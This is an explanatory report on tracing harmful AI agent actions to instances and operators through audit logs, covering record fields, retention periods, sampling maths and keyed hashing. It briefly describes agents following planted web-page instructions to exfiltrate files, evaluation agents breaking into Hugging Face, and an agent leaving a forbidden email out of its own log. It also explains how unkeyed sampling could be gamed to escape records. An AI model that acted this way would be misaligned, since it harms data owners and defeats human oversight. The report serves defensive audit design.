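# Attributing harmful AI agent actions to an agent instance or operator from sampled audit logs

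## Who can be identified, and who holds the records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to take actions it chooses, such as sending email, querying databases, running code or placing orders. When an action causes harm, attribution means working out which agent took it and who is responsible for that agent. Most of the evidence comes from audit logs, which are records of actions that companies keep so that people can reconstruct and check them later. These logs are often incomplete.

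In an invented example, 100,000 agent instances run on a platform under 5,000 operator accounts and take one billion actions a day. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context, tools and task. An operator is the person or organisation that deploys agents and holds the account they run under. A model provider, the company that hosts the agents' language model, logs each call by account. One afternoon, an agent on the platform emails a customer's file to an outside address, and the customer hears of it two days later. The attribution problem is to work out which instance sent the email and which operator's account it ran under.

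The average account has 20 instances, and the average instance takes 10,000 actions a day, or about one every nine seconds. Someone who knows only the minute the email was sent still has about 694,000 actions to choose from.

### Five answers to "who"

The question has at least five possible answers, and they are good for different things.

| Level | What it is | What someone can do after finding it |
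|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of an agent | Stop that run, and look at what it had read and which tools it held |
| Session | The series of model calls that the provider groups together as one run or conversation | Read the model's inputs and outputs, and preserve them as evidence |
| Deployment | A configured agent (model, instructions, tools, permissions) from which many instances may run | Fix the instructions or withdraw a permission, for every copy at once |
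| Account | The customer record under which the model calls arrive | Warn the holder, slow the traffic down, or suspend the account |
| Operator | A person or organisation with a name and an address | Start legal process, or claim compensation |

A remedy at the wrong level can leave the fault in place or stop instances that weren't involved. Suppose all 20 of an account's instances come from the same deployment. If the fault is a permission that lets the agent email anybody, stopping the instance that sent the file leaves 19 others with the same permission. If the configuration was fine, but one instance had read a web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it, suspending the account also stops 19 runs that had nothing to do with the email.

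*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to tell running programs apart. However, an agent's actions don't include such a number by default. Knowing which machine handled a call may not identify the instance either, because the provider may process calls from several instances together on the same machine.

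Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API (the interface through which customers' software calls the model) into sessions of agent activity, though it can do so in Claude Code, its own coding agent. For an agent that a customer has built, the provider may therefore hold thousands of single calls under one account, with no record of which ones belong to the same run.

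An account doesn't by itself identify a person. Agents are not legal entities, so a lawsuit needs a person or company as the defendant, and Chan and colleagues observe that some services have only a pseudonym for their users. They use "identity binding" to mean verifying a legal identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. Number plates work much like this, since a registry connects the car to a driver.

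An investigator can trace an instance towards its operator mostly by looking up records, provided somebody kept the register. Going from the operator to the instance requires a search. Even with the right account, the investigator has to sift through an average of 200,000 actions a day (again a calculated figure) to find the one that sent the file.

### What each party can see

The customer is the affected party, meaning whoever suffers or observes the harmful action from outside. The customer has the email, which includes a sender's address, a time, an attachment, and perhaps the network address of a mail server. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evidence does not identify the model provider, the session, or the account behind the agent.

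The operator can see the most because it runs the software around the model, but it also has the most to lose from handing over its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want from the operator and the model's developer: the inputs and outputs of every component, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, the errors, and how the agent gained access. An outsider who reports an incident may have none of this information.

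The model provider sees the text going into and out of the model, with a time and an account attached, but does not see the tools run. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its traffic are evaluations. In the case of the file, the provider might find a model output that orders an email with an attachment, but only a record further along, at the mail server, can show whether the email was sent. Whoever runs that server also has a limited view. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a tool's provider knows only the outputs that concern its own service.

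The customer can see the event but can't link it to an account, while the model provider has account records but doesn't know which of them is tied to the event. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in was attributed, according to Chocron and colleagues, only after the two companies' separate investigations connected. They propose planting a canary, a chosen signal in content that the agent will read, and having the provider search its log for it. This method assumes a log with a session identifier on every call, which is more than Anthropic says it has for agents on its public API.

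Investigators already link agents' actions to their operators, one case at a time, using platform records, payment trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept this but argue that the method won't keep up once agents produce incidents at machine speed. They draw an analogy with software vulnerabilities, where reports rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the US standards agency that processes them fell behind. Their worry seems reasonable, but they give no count of agent incidents.

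Some providers run their own agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and can follow an agent's work from start to finish. On the example platform, the operator and provider are separate companies, and the customer has to persuade at least one of them to investigate.

### Three ways a log can be partial

If the operator does check its log and finds no entry for the email, it could be that none of its agents sent it. An agent may also have sent it without the log showing it, for any of several reasons.

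A record of the harmful action may never have existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) mentions that a less detailed log may hold only summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour. An agent can also act by a route that its logging doesn't cover. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that any later investigation can gather surviving evidence but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small proof of the same idea using two histories. In one, an agent sends two permitted emails. In the other, it sends the same two and then a forbidden third, which it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both, so no rule that reads only that log can distinguish the two histories.

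In other cases the record existed but somebody deleted it, usually for ordinary reasons. Ezell and colleagues give Anthropic's retention period as of 2025 as 30 days by default, and up to two years where the company had detected a violation of its usage policies. If nobody flagged an action, the record of it may be gone by the time a customer complains on day 31. (Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default, so there would be no record to delete.) Accidents can also destroy records. In one of the cases that Zhao and colleagues construct, a storage migration destroys an hour of a server's log, including the only record that could have shown whether a person had approved a particular email. They judge that email "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate finding.

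The third possibility is that the record is stored but nobody has read it. On a platform with a billion actions a day, nearly every record goes unread, since a person reading one per second would need almost 32 years to get through a single day's log. This is the only one of the three gaps that an investigator can fix after the event, by searching the stored records.

"We log a sample" can therefore describe two different situations. One company might store every action for a month and have analysts review one in a thousand, while another stores only one in a thousand. The two might publish the same statistics, but only the first can examine the other 999 actions later.

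From outside, a missing entry looks the same whether the agent never wrote it or somebody removed it later. Zhao and colleagues construct another case, in which a mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, lists four external emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. The log is signed and passes every check. Perhaps the agent sent the extra email by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log lost an entry, or a person sent that email from the agent's account. The gateway's list reveals the missing email, and a record kept by somebody else is the usual way to get around a gap in one party's log. Nian and colleagues report experiments in which they partially recovered information about responsibility when conventional logs were missing. Such recovery still depends on traces that survived somewhere, and the platform may have none.

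### How common, or who

A sample that makes it impossible to identify the sender may still be excellent for estimating how common a type of action is. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is Anthropic's own example. The sampling error is about 0.02 percentage points either way (calculated from the sample size and rate), so the main uncertainty is whether Claude labelled the calls correctly. The sample is good evidence of how common irreversible actions are in one provider's traffic.

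Now put a random sample of one action in a thousand on the illustrative platform. It keeps a million records a day. If the same 0.8% held there, about 8,000 of the records would show irreversible actions, enough to estimate their share to within roughly 2% of its value. The chance that the sample includes the email with the customer's file is one in a thousand. (All of this is arithmetic, and it assumes that sampling treats every action alike.)

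Any harmful action can stand in for the others when estimating prevalence, but attribution requires a record of the specific action, or at least of something from the same run. Sampling more records barely helps with attribution. Going from a million records a day to ten million makes an already precise prevalence estimate more precise, but still misses the email 99 times in 100.

A careful analyst estimating a rate will also strip out names, because the estimate doesn't depend on who took each action. Anthropic's analysis goes further and, to protect privacy, excludes any cluster of activity with too few customers, so a task that only a handful of customers perform never appears in the results. That is sensible for a public study, but it removes the cases an investigator is looking for, since many culprits are operators doing something that no other operator does. Sampling by tool call also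 gives the most weight to agents that make many calls, so an instance that reads a file, sends it and stops makes up almost none of the sample.

### False records, and operators who hide

The cases so far involve records that may be incomplete but are accurate. Zhao and colleagues assume this in their proofs, where the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Spoofing means falsifying the source of a record or message, or the action it shows, so it breaks this assumption.

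*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that a request to an online service may include the name of the AI system behind it, but that any attacker can copy the name. The paper proposes IDs for individual instances, somewhat like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history. An attacker could alter such an ID on its way to the recipient, make up an ID and claim that a trusted author issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. The last attack would be the worst for the customer with the lost file, because every check on the ID itself would succeed and the investigation would lead to the wrong operator.

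An investigator has more of this to fear from some operators than from others. Chocron and colleagues separate benign operators, who did not want the harm, from malicious ones, who deployed the agent to cause it. This distinction concerns only intent, so a benign operator may still be careless or liable. In one of their examples, which resembles the missing file case, a browsing agent encounters an instruction planted on a web page and begins sending data out. An honest operator in that position has good reason to open its logs, confirm that the account is its own and repair the deployment. Its records are incomplete in the ordinary ways, but nobody has doctored them.

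When an operator is trying to hide, the same logs are less reliable as evidence, because the operator can delete entries or write false ones. It can also put a filter between the outside world and the model that rewrites whatever the agent reads, so that the provider's log no longer matches what the affected party saw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers can design a scenario to spread responsibility across the developer, operator, user and tool so that none of them stands out. The hijacked-browser case involves both an honest operator, to whom the account leads, and a hidden attacker, who planted the instruction without using an account.

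An operator can also avoid the model provider by running a downloadable model on its own machines, so that only the operator has a log of the model's calls. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their scope, arguing that the most capable models are available only through providers' interfaces and that malicious operators want capability as much as anyone. They cite an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The argument is good as long as hosted models stay clearly ahead of downloadable ones.

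## What each record must contain and how long it must be kept

An agent makes a single tool call to send an email, so the email with the customer's file should leave one main record in the operator's log. An investigator needs eleven fields in that record. The platform and the entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | instance 48213 | Which running copy should the operator stop and examine? |
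| Deployment | invoice assistant, version 12 | Do other instances share the fault? |
| Account | account 0417 | Whom can the model provider warn or suspend? |
| User | employee 88 | On whose behalf was the agent working? |
| Parent task | task 9031, from instance 48190 | What set the agent going? |
| Tool | send email | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | recipient's address, message text, attachment | Which file went out, and to whom? |
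| Result | accepted by mail server, message ID 7c1e | Did the email actually leave? |
| Authorisation used | mail credential 5512 | Which permission let it through? |
| Policy decision | allowed by rule 7, no human approval | Did anything check the email first? |
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC | Which record belongs to the email the customer complained about? |

Each record must contain the result of a tool call as well as its arguments, because the call can fail. For example, an agent that tries four times to send an email and succeeds once leaves four sets of arguments for one email. The message ID in the result also lets the investigator find that email in the receiving server's log.

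How precise the recorded time must be depends on the traffic. At 200,000 actions a day in the right account, a time recorded to the minute leaves about 139 possible actions, and a time recorded to the second leaves two or three. If the operator's clock and the mail server's can differ by 30 seconds either way, even a time recorded to the second leaves about 139.

Several fields only refer to information stored elsewhere. "Version 12" and "credential 5512" are useful only if the operator has also kept version 12 itself and the list of who received which credential. An operator that keeps its action records for a year but deletes that list after a month will have eleven months of credential numbers that nobody can look up.

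The user field can correctly identify who made a request, but it may not show whose data the agent used. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users through shared memory, where material stored for one user could be reapplied to another without any attacker.

None of the eleven fields shows what the model had read before it sent the email. The record could look identical whether the employee asked for the file to be sent or a web page contained a planted instruction to send it. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends storing the full text sent to the model and putting a digest of it in the record. A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that doesn't directly reveal the text. The post reports no tests, but the advice seems right for hijacked agents, because the stored text would include the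 instruction that hijacked them.

### A chain with three missing callers

A delegation chain is the sequence from a user through agents and tools by which an action came about. Suppose the email took four steps and the operator recorded all of them, but only the mail tool's record names its caller. (A skill is a packaged set of instructions or code that an agent can load.)

| Step | What happened | Component that acted | Caller in the record |
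|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee asks for the month's invoices to go out | Planning agent | blank |
| 2 | The planning agent hands the job to a mail agent | Mail agent | blank |
| 3 | The mail agent runs a "send document" skill | Skill | blank |
| 4 | The skill calls the mail tool, which sends the file | Mail tool | "send document" skill |

The investigator can trace the email back to the mail tool and then to the skill, but no further. Any instance with access to the skill could have run it. The log records that a mail agent received a job and a planning agent started one, but nothing links either agent to this email.

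Timing might narrow the search. Nian and colleagues say a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the mail agent probably received its job within 30 seconds of the skill running. If the account's mail agents together receive 500 jobs an hour (another invented figure), about four other jobs would arrive in that time, leaving the investigator with roughly five candidates. There would be more at the end of the month, when all the invoices go out together.

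Every record needs to include the caller's identifier, and that identifier has to point to a specific instance, since "mail agent" might describe twenty of them. Copying the identifier into each record is easy inside one company's software, but harder when another vendor supplies a skill that doesn't pass the identifier on. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how to capture the whole chain of calls without forcing every agent framework to use one record format.

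### Five dimensions, and how to measure them

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give, which they write as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ the responsible component or chain, and $\sigma$ the protection on the evidence. The log needs a separate property for each part, and the paper calls these properties action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Without evidence integrity, meaning protection against later changes, an auditor can't trust the other four.

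Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious of these. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send one email, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with different content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, a reader can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the check. The paper measures both the share of phases that the log covers and how much is missing, because a log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand.

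Coverage, in the paper's sense, is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the log. Write $S$ for the relevant actions and $\hat F(s)$ for the fields about action $s$ that survive anywhere in the log:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{s \in S : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S|}$$

Fidelity looks only at the covered actions, $S_{cov}$, and asks how much of each one survived. $F(s)$ is the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what the action did to the outside world:

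$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F(s)|}$$

A log that notes every tool call but omits all arguments and results has coverage of 1 and fidelity close to 0.

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log yields the entire chain, from the component that acted back to the person who started it. With $\rho(s)$ for the true chain and $\hat\rho(s)$ for the part that an investigator can recover without a break,

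$$\text{attribution completeness} = \frac{|\{s \in S : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S|}$$

If the four records above have complete inputs, outputs and times, coverage and fidelity are both 1, but attribution completeness is 0. The email's true chain has five links (mail tool, skill, mail agent, planning agent, employee), and the investigator recovers two of them.

Completeness gives no credit for a partly recovered chain. Filling in the callers at steps 2 and 3 would let the investigator trace back to the planning agent, but the score would still be 0 because no chain reaches the employee. The paper also defines an average recovered depth, which would rise from 1.25 links to 2.5, out of a possible 3.5 (calculated for this chain). Depth is more useful for finding which instance to stop, while finding who gave the order requires the complete chain.

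Coverage and attribution completeness are both calculated by dividing by the number of relevant actions that took place. If the log is incomplete, that number has to come from another source, such as a mail server's list. The paper leaves the passing thresholds to each deployment and offers no evidence on how to choose them.

### One missing field

The paper's only proposition concerns structural policies, which are rules a machine can check, such as "an email with customer data to an outside address needs a person's prior approval". The result of checking a log against such a rule is comply, violate, or undecidable (written $\bot$).

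Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that policy $\pi$ requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the nonempty set of steps whose records could help decide $\pi$. The proposition is that if some field in $F_\pi$ is absent from the records of every step in $S_\pi$, the result is $\bot$. This follows because a verdict requires each field in $F_\pi$ to appear in at least one of these records.

If the operator's record format has no approval field, and approval has left no trace elsewhere, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule about customer data, however many emails are recorded. The same is true of every other rule that depends on approval. If four of an operator's ten rules need the field, the auditor can check at most six.

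Nian and colleagues concede that this "is not a deep result", and it is also slightly too strong. If every email in the log went to an inside address, the operator has complied with a rule about outside emails whether or not the log has an approval field. The proposition excludes such cases by assuming that a verdict always needs every required field. It also doesn't show that having the field is enough, since an approval recorded for one email doesn't settle whether anybody approved the next. For the email with the customer's file, though, nobody can check the rule without the field.

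### Where to write the record

The operator's own software is the best place to capture context. Darinor recommends capturing it in the harness, the program that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, because all text passes through the harness before reaching the model and every call passes through it before running. A harness can fill in all eleven fields if the operator passes it the user and the parent task. The drawback is that the system under investigation produces the log.

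A tool gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent that every tool call must pass through. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which some of them built. It records each call's tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. For an instance on the example platform that takes 10,000 actions a day, this would add about 83 seconds of delay a day. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, but it also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If that rate held on the example platform, the gateway would interrupt up to 12 million harmless actions a day. A gateway that only recorded calls would avoid this. Aegis records the component that made the call and its session, but not the full chain above them, so it would have the same gap as the four-step example.

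The records a model provider can keep depend on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, several of Claude's tools, including those for running shell commands and editing text, run in the customer's environment. Claude's code-execution tool runs in containers that Anthropic hosts, and Anthropic may hold their data for up to 30 days. An agent's own mail tool also runs in the customer's environment, so the provider's record of the email would lack the result, the policy decision and probably the user.

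The receiving mail service can record the result and the time without relying on the operator, but its only evidence of who sent the email is the credential.

### Shared credentials

Suppose the account's 20 instances all log in to the mail service with the same password. The service's log shows one identity for all 20, so an investigator who has only that log starts with a 5% chance of picking the right instance, or less if staff also use the mailbox. Changing the password to stop one instance stops all 20. An agent that uses an employee's own login is worse because, as Darinor observes, the log records everything the agent does under that employee's name.

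If each instance has its own credential, the operator can usually trace a log entry to the instance that made it. An entry for credential 5512 leads to instance 48213, as long as the operator has kept the register of which credential belongs to which instance. This attribution fails if the instance passes its credential to a sub-agent or if somebody steals it.

Some researchers have proposed signed tokens that record which powers a user gave an agent. Nian and colleagues point out that these tokens cover only the authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. A shared password matters much less if the operator's log already has the instance and message ID.

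### How long the providers keep their logs

The longer records are kept, the more harm will be noticed before they are deleted. If the delay before someone noticed were exponentially distributed with a mean of 45 days, 51% of cases would surface after day 30 and about 2% after six months. The 45 days is an invented figure, and an operator would need to replace it with one based on its own history of complaints. At one kilobyte per record, six months of the platform's actions would take up about 183 terabytes. Storing 100 kilobytes of model input with each record would raise that to about 18,000 terabytes.

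Anyone who relies on the model provider's logs has them only for as long as the provider keeps them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or a third party. Anthropic has a similar rule for its API and deletes data within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Anthropic keeps classification scores for flagged content for up to seven years, much longer than it keeps the content itself.

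A promise to delete records "up to" or "within" 30 days sets a maximum retention period, so the records may already be gone by day 29. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, which makes it hard to count on a full 30 days.

Some providers set a minimum retention period. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main interfaces for building agents, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who otherwise have zero-retention contracts. Anthropic says it keeps this data because some misuse, such as an espionage campaign or an attacker trying hundreds of versions of one prompt,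 becomes visible only across many requests.

Even under a zero-retention contract for its other models, Anthropic may store prompts and responses if the law requires it or its safety systems flag the content. It also keeps the safety classifiers' results. OpenAI's zero-retention terms exclude customer content from the abuse logs, but OpenAI may withdraw those terms from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. An investigator might therefore learn that a classifier flagged something in a zero-retention account, but an ordinary email with an attachment might never trigger a flag.

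How long a record lasts and who holds it can depend on more than the contract. Anthropic stores session transcripts from its Claude Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, and here the customer is the operator, who may be the party under suspicion. When an operator uses a Covered Model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company holds the retained data, so an investigator would need to request it from that company instead of Anthropic. OpenAI says that data sent to third-party tool servers is subject to those servers' own policies.

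### What the law requires, and the case for keeping less

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and deployer, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name; a different company may host the model. The deployer is normally the operator.

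An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. As of October 2026, the six-month rule therefore doesn't bind anybody yet, and an agent that only sends invoices would probably fall outside it even after it takes effect. Except for certain biometric systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain, so it probably wouldn't require an operator to record callers.

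The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and restricts how long anyone may keep it in a form that identifies people. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation, so these limits still apply for now.

Operators have strong reasons to keep less even without the GDPR. An operator that logs full arguments holds a second copy of every file its agents have sent, and theft of that log would do far more damage than the one stray email. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an agent may choose not to store its inputs, to protect users' privacy.

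One compromise is to keep the text for a month and a trimmed record for longer, with a digest replacing the message and attachment. The trimmed record still contains personal data because it names employee 88. The digest is also limited as evidence, because it no longer matches if even one character of the file changes. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and similar measures, but acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

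### A complaint on day 45

Suppose the customer hears about the file 45 days after the email instead of two days after. The operator deleted all its records after 30 days, and so did the model provider, whose classifiers flagged nothing. The receiving mail service keeps its log for 90 days, but its entry shows the password that all 20 instances share, so the investigator can identify the account but not the instance, the task or the user.

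If the operator had kept trimmed records for six months, it could compute a digest of the file the customer recovered and search those records for it. A match would identify instance 48213, task 9031 and employee 88, and would show that no person approved the email. But the text the model read was deleted on day 30 and can't be recovered from its digest. The operator could fix the approval rule but might never learn whether the agent had misread its instructions or followed a planted one.

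A complaint on day 28 could fail in the same way if the operator spent three days finding the right call before asking the model provider for it. The operator could instead immediately ask for everything the account did in that minute, about 139 actions on average, and look for the email afterwards.

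## Choosing which actions to record

A retention period doesn't help if the operator never stored the record. If the operator stores only a sample, the probability that a given record is stored is the sampling rate, $p$.

An investigator may not need every record of a harmful act. Call a record decisive if it would be enough by itself to tie the act to an instance. If a harm leaves $k$ decisive records and the operator samples each one independently, the chance of losing any particular record is $1-p$ and the chance of losing all of them is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

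$$P(\text{at least one survives}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Sampling rate | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | Decisive records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 2,994 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | about 298 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 29 |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to 0.95, which gives $k = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. At low rates this is close to $3/p$.

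An agent that tried 300 passwords on somebody's account would leave about 300 decisive records, and an operator that keeps one record in a hundred would very probably have at least one of them. A single act, such as emailing the customer's file, is the worst case because it leaves only one decisive record, and the chance of capturing that record equals the sampling rate. To be 95% sure of having the record of that email, the operator would have to keep 95% of all its records.

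Engineers who sample their logs are mostly looking for problems that recur. Google built Dapper to follow a request, such as a web search, through all the machines that handle it. The records from one request make up a trace, and Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) report in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that the first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. They argue that such low rates don't hinder most important analyses of busy services, because if a notable pattern appears once, "it will surface thousands of times". The formula supports this, since a pattern that occurs in 3,000 traces has about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common standards for monitoring software, similarly says in its *Sampling* guidance that samples of 1% or less often represent the rest very accurately.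 This reasoning holds for recurring problems such as slow servers, but the customer's file left the platform only once, so sampling at these rates would very probably miss it.

### Whether to sample at all

Google sampled requests to avoid slowing them down, a reason that mostly doesn't apply to agents. When Dapper traced every request to a web-search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%, but when it traced one in 1,024, any slowdown was too small to measure. An agent spends seconds waiting for its model to respond, so the time it takes to write a log entry hardly matters.

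Storage may not be much of an obstacle either. At one kilobyte per record, 30 days of the example platform's actions take up 30 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $600 a month for the whole platform. Adding 100 kilobytes of model input to each record raises the bill to roughly $60,000 a month, or $12 for each of the 5,000 operators. A service that indexes the records for search would charge more, but an operator could index only a few and store the rest cheaply.

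Some monitoring companies advise customers not to sample agent activity. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* recommends capturing every agent run and warns that a customer who samples at 10% misses 90% of agent failures. Honeycomb tells customers to keep all their generative-AI records and sample other data instead. It argues that each of these records corresponds to a model call the customer has already paid for, so the volume of records can't grow unless the model bill grows too. Both companies sell monitoring services and have an interest in customers sending more data, but the arithmetic supports their advice.

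Privacy is a better reason to keep less data. Chan and colleagues suggest that a log might include only actions above a certain level of significance, depending on the behaviour of interest, privacy and storage. An operator could also keep short records of every action and sample only the accompanying text, or keep only a digest of each action.

### Keeping a chain together

The four records behind the email came from the planning agent, the mail agent, the skill and the mail tool. If the operator samples each independently at 10%, the chance of keeping all four is $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. The chance of keeping at least one is about 34%, so the investigator is far more likely to find part of the chain than all of it.

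With trace-consistent sampling, the operator keeps or drops all of a task's records together. The chance of having the complete chain is then 10%, and this takes the same amount of storage as independent sampling. If every task on the platform had four records, either method would store 100 million records a day. Independent sampling would leave about 25,000 complete chains, and trace-consistent sampling would leave 25 million (calculated).

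The drawback of trace-consistent sampling is that the operator more often has no record of the harmful acts. Suppose an agent copies 100 customer files during one task, and the record of any one copy would identify the agent. Independent sampling at 1% has a 63% chance of keeping at least one of these records. Trace-consistent sampling at the same rate has a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of keeping none. If the 100 acts were in 100 separate tasks, both methods would have the same chance of keeping at least one. Independent sampling will identify more culprits if each record names the instance, the account and the user. Trace-consistent sampling is better when the investigator has to piece the chain together from several records or explain what led to the act.

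Keeping a task's records together is easy when one program writes the whole log, but the four components may run on different machines and keep their own logs. They need a way to make the same decision about whether to record a task without communicating each time.

Network engineers had already solved a similar problem with packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. *Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation* (Duffield and Grossglauser, 2001) describes a way to trace the paths packets take across a network. If each link sampled packets at random, nobody could reconstruct a particular packet's path. Instead, every link applies the same hash function, which turns a packet's content into a number that looks random, and selects the packet if the number falls within a chosen range. Because each link computes the same number for the same packet, the packet is sampled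 either on every link it crosses or on none.

An agent system can hash the task identifier instead of a packet's content. When an employee starts task 9031, the software gives it a random identifier, and each component passes that identifier on with the work. Each component combines the identifier with a shared key and hashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. At a 10% sampling rate, a component keeps its record if the number is below 0.1. If the hash for task 9031 is 0.0437, all four components keep their records.

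Dapper used the same method, without the key, to choose which traces to put in long-term storage. It hashed the trace identifier, so it kept or discarded all the records of one request together, even if they came from thousands of machines.

The identifier must stay the same throughout the task. Duffield and Grossglauser excluded from the hash the parts of a packet that routers change, because a changed input would produce a different number. If the mail agent gave its part of the job a new identifier, a separate random draw would in effect decide whether to keep the records from the skill and the mail tool, and the chance of having all four records would fall to 1%.

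Components can use different sampling rates. In an OpenTelemetry example, one service keeps every trace, another keeps one in 10 and a third keeps one in 1,000. The method compares 56 random bits in the trace identifier, without hashing them, with a threshold for each service. Any trace that passes the strictest threshold also passes the others, so one trace in 1,000 is complete. In general, the share of complete chains equals the lowest rate among the services. With independent sampling, it would be the product of the rates, which is one in 10,000 here. An operator could keep every record from the mail tool, which sends messages out, and a tenth of those from the planning agent, and 10% of its chains would still be complete.

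### Who holds the key

If the operator can calculate the hash in advance, it knows which tasks will leave no record. A fixed, public function works well if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator could do its harmful work in tasks it knows the sample will exclude, while its log shows a normal-looking 10% of everything else.

Goldberg and Rexford, in *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, recommend a cryptographic function with a secret key wherever several points have to agree on a sample and somebody may want to avoid it. Without the key, outsiders can't predict what will be selected. The people running the system should replace the key whenever information about past selections gets out, for example through a bill. Zseby and co-authors add, in a 2009 internet standard on packet selection, that the change has to reach every observation point at roughly the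 same time. Otherwise some components would still be using the old key, and the chains would be incomplete.

In the network case, customers sending traffic had a motive to avoid the sample, and the network company held the key. With AI agents, the operator may have that motive, and it also runs the harness around the model. If the harness decides which records to keep, it needs the key, so the operator has the key too.

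The operator could instead send every record to a collector run by somebody else, such as the platform or an auditor. The collector would hold the key and do the sampling. This uses some bandwidth, and an outsider briefly receives everything, which operators handling medical or legal files may refuse. It also doesn't help if the operator never sends the record.

OpenTelemetry's method, as described, has no secret key. It also passes the sampling threshold along with requests that a service has chosen to record, so any component that can read such a request can tell that it is being recorded. That is reasonable for a company monitoring its own software, but an operator trying to hide something shouldn't be able to see which actions are being recorded.

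### Deciding before or after the task

In OpenTelemetry, head sampling means deciding as early as possible, typically at the start of a trace, whether to keep it. This is simple and efficient, but it happens before anyone knows what the task will do. When the employee asked for the invoices to be sent, task 9031 looked like any other invoice job.

With tail sampling, the software waits until it has all or most of a task's records before deciding whether to keep them. It can then keep every task that failed, took too long or used a particular tool. But it has to hold all the records in the meantime. OpenTelemetry says this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded tail sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method. Some agents work for much longer than an hour, but even if tasks on the platform last an hour on average, about 42 million records would be waiting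 at any moment, or 4.2 terabytes if each included 100 kilobytes of model input (calculated).

Tail sampling also needs a rule for recognising harm. The usual criteria, errors and long delays, would miss the email because the mail server accepted it promptly and the task finished normally. The customer complained two days later, long after the sampling decision.

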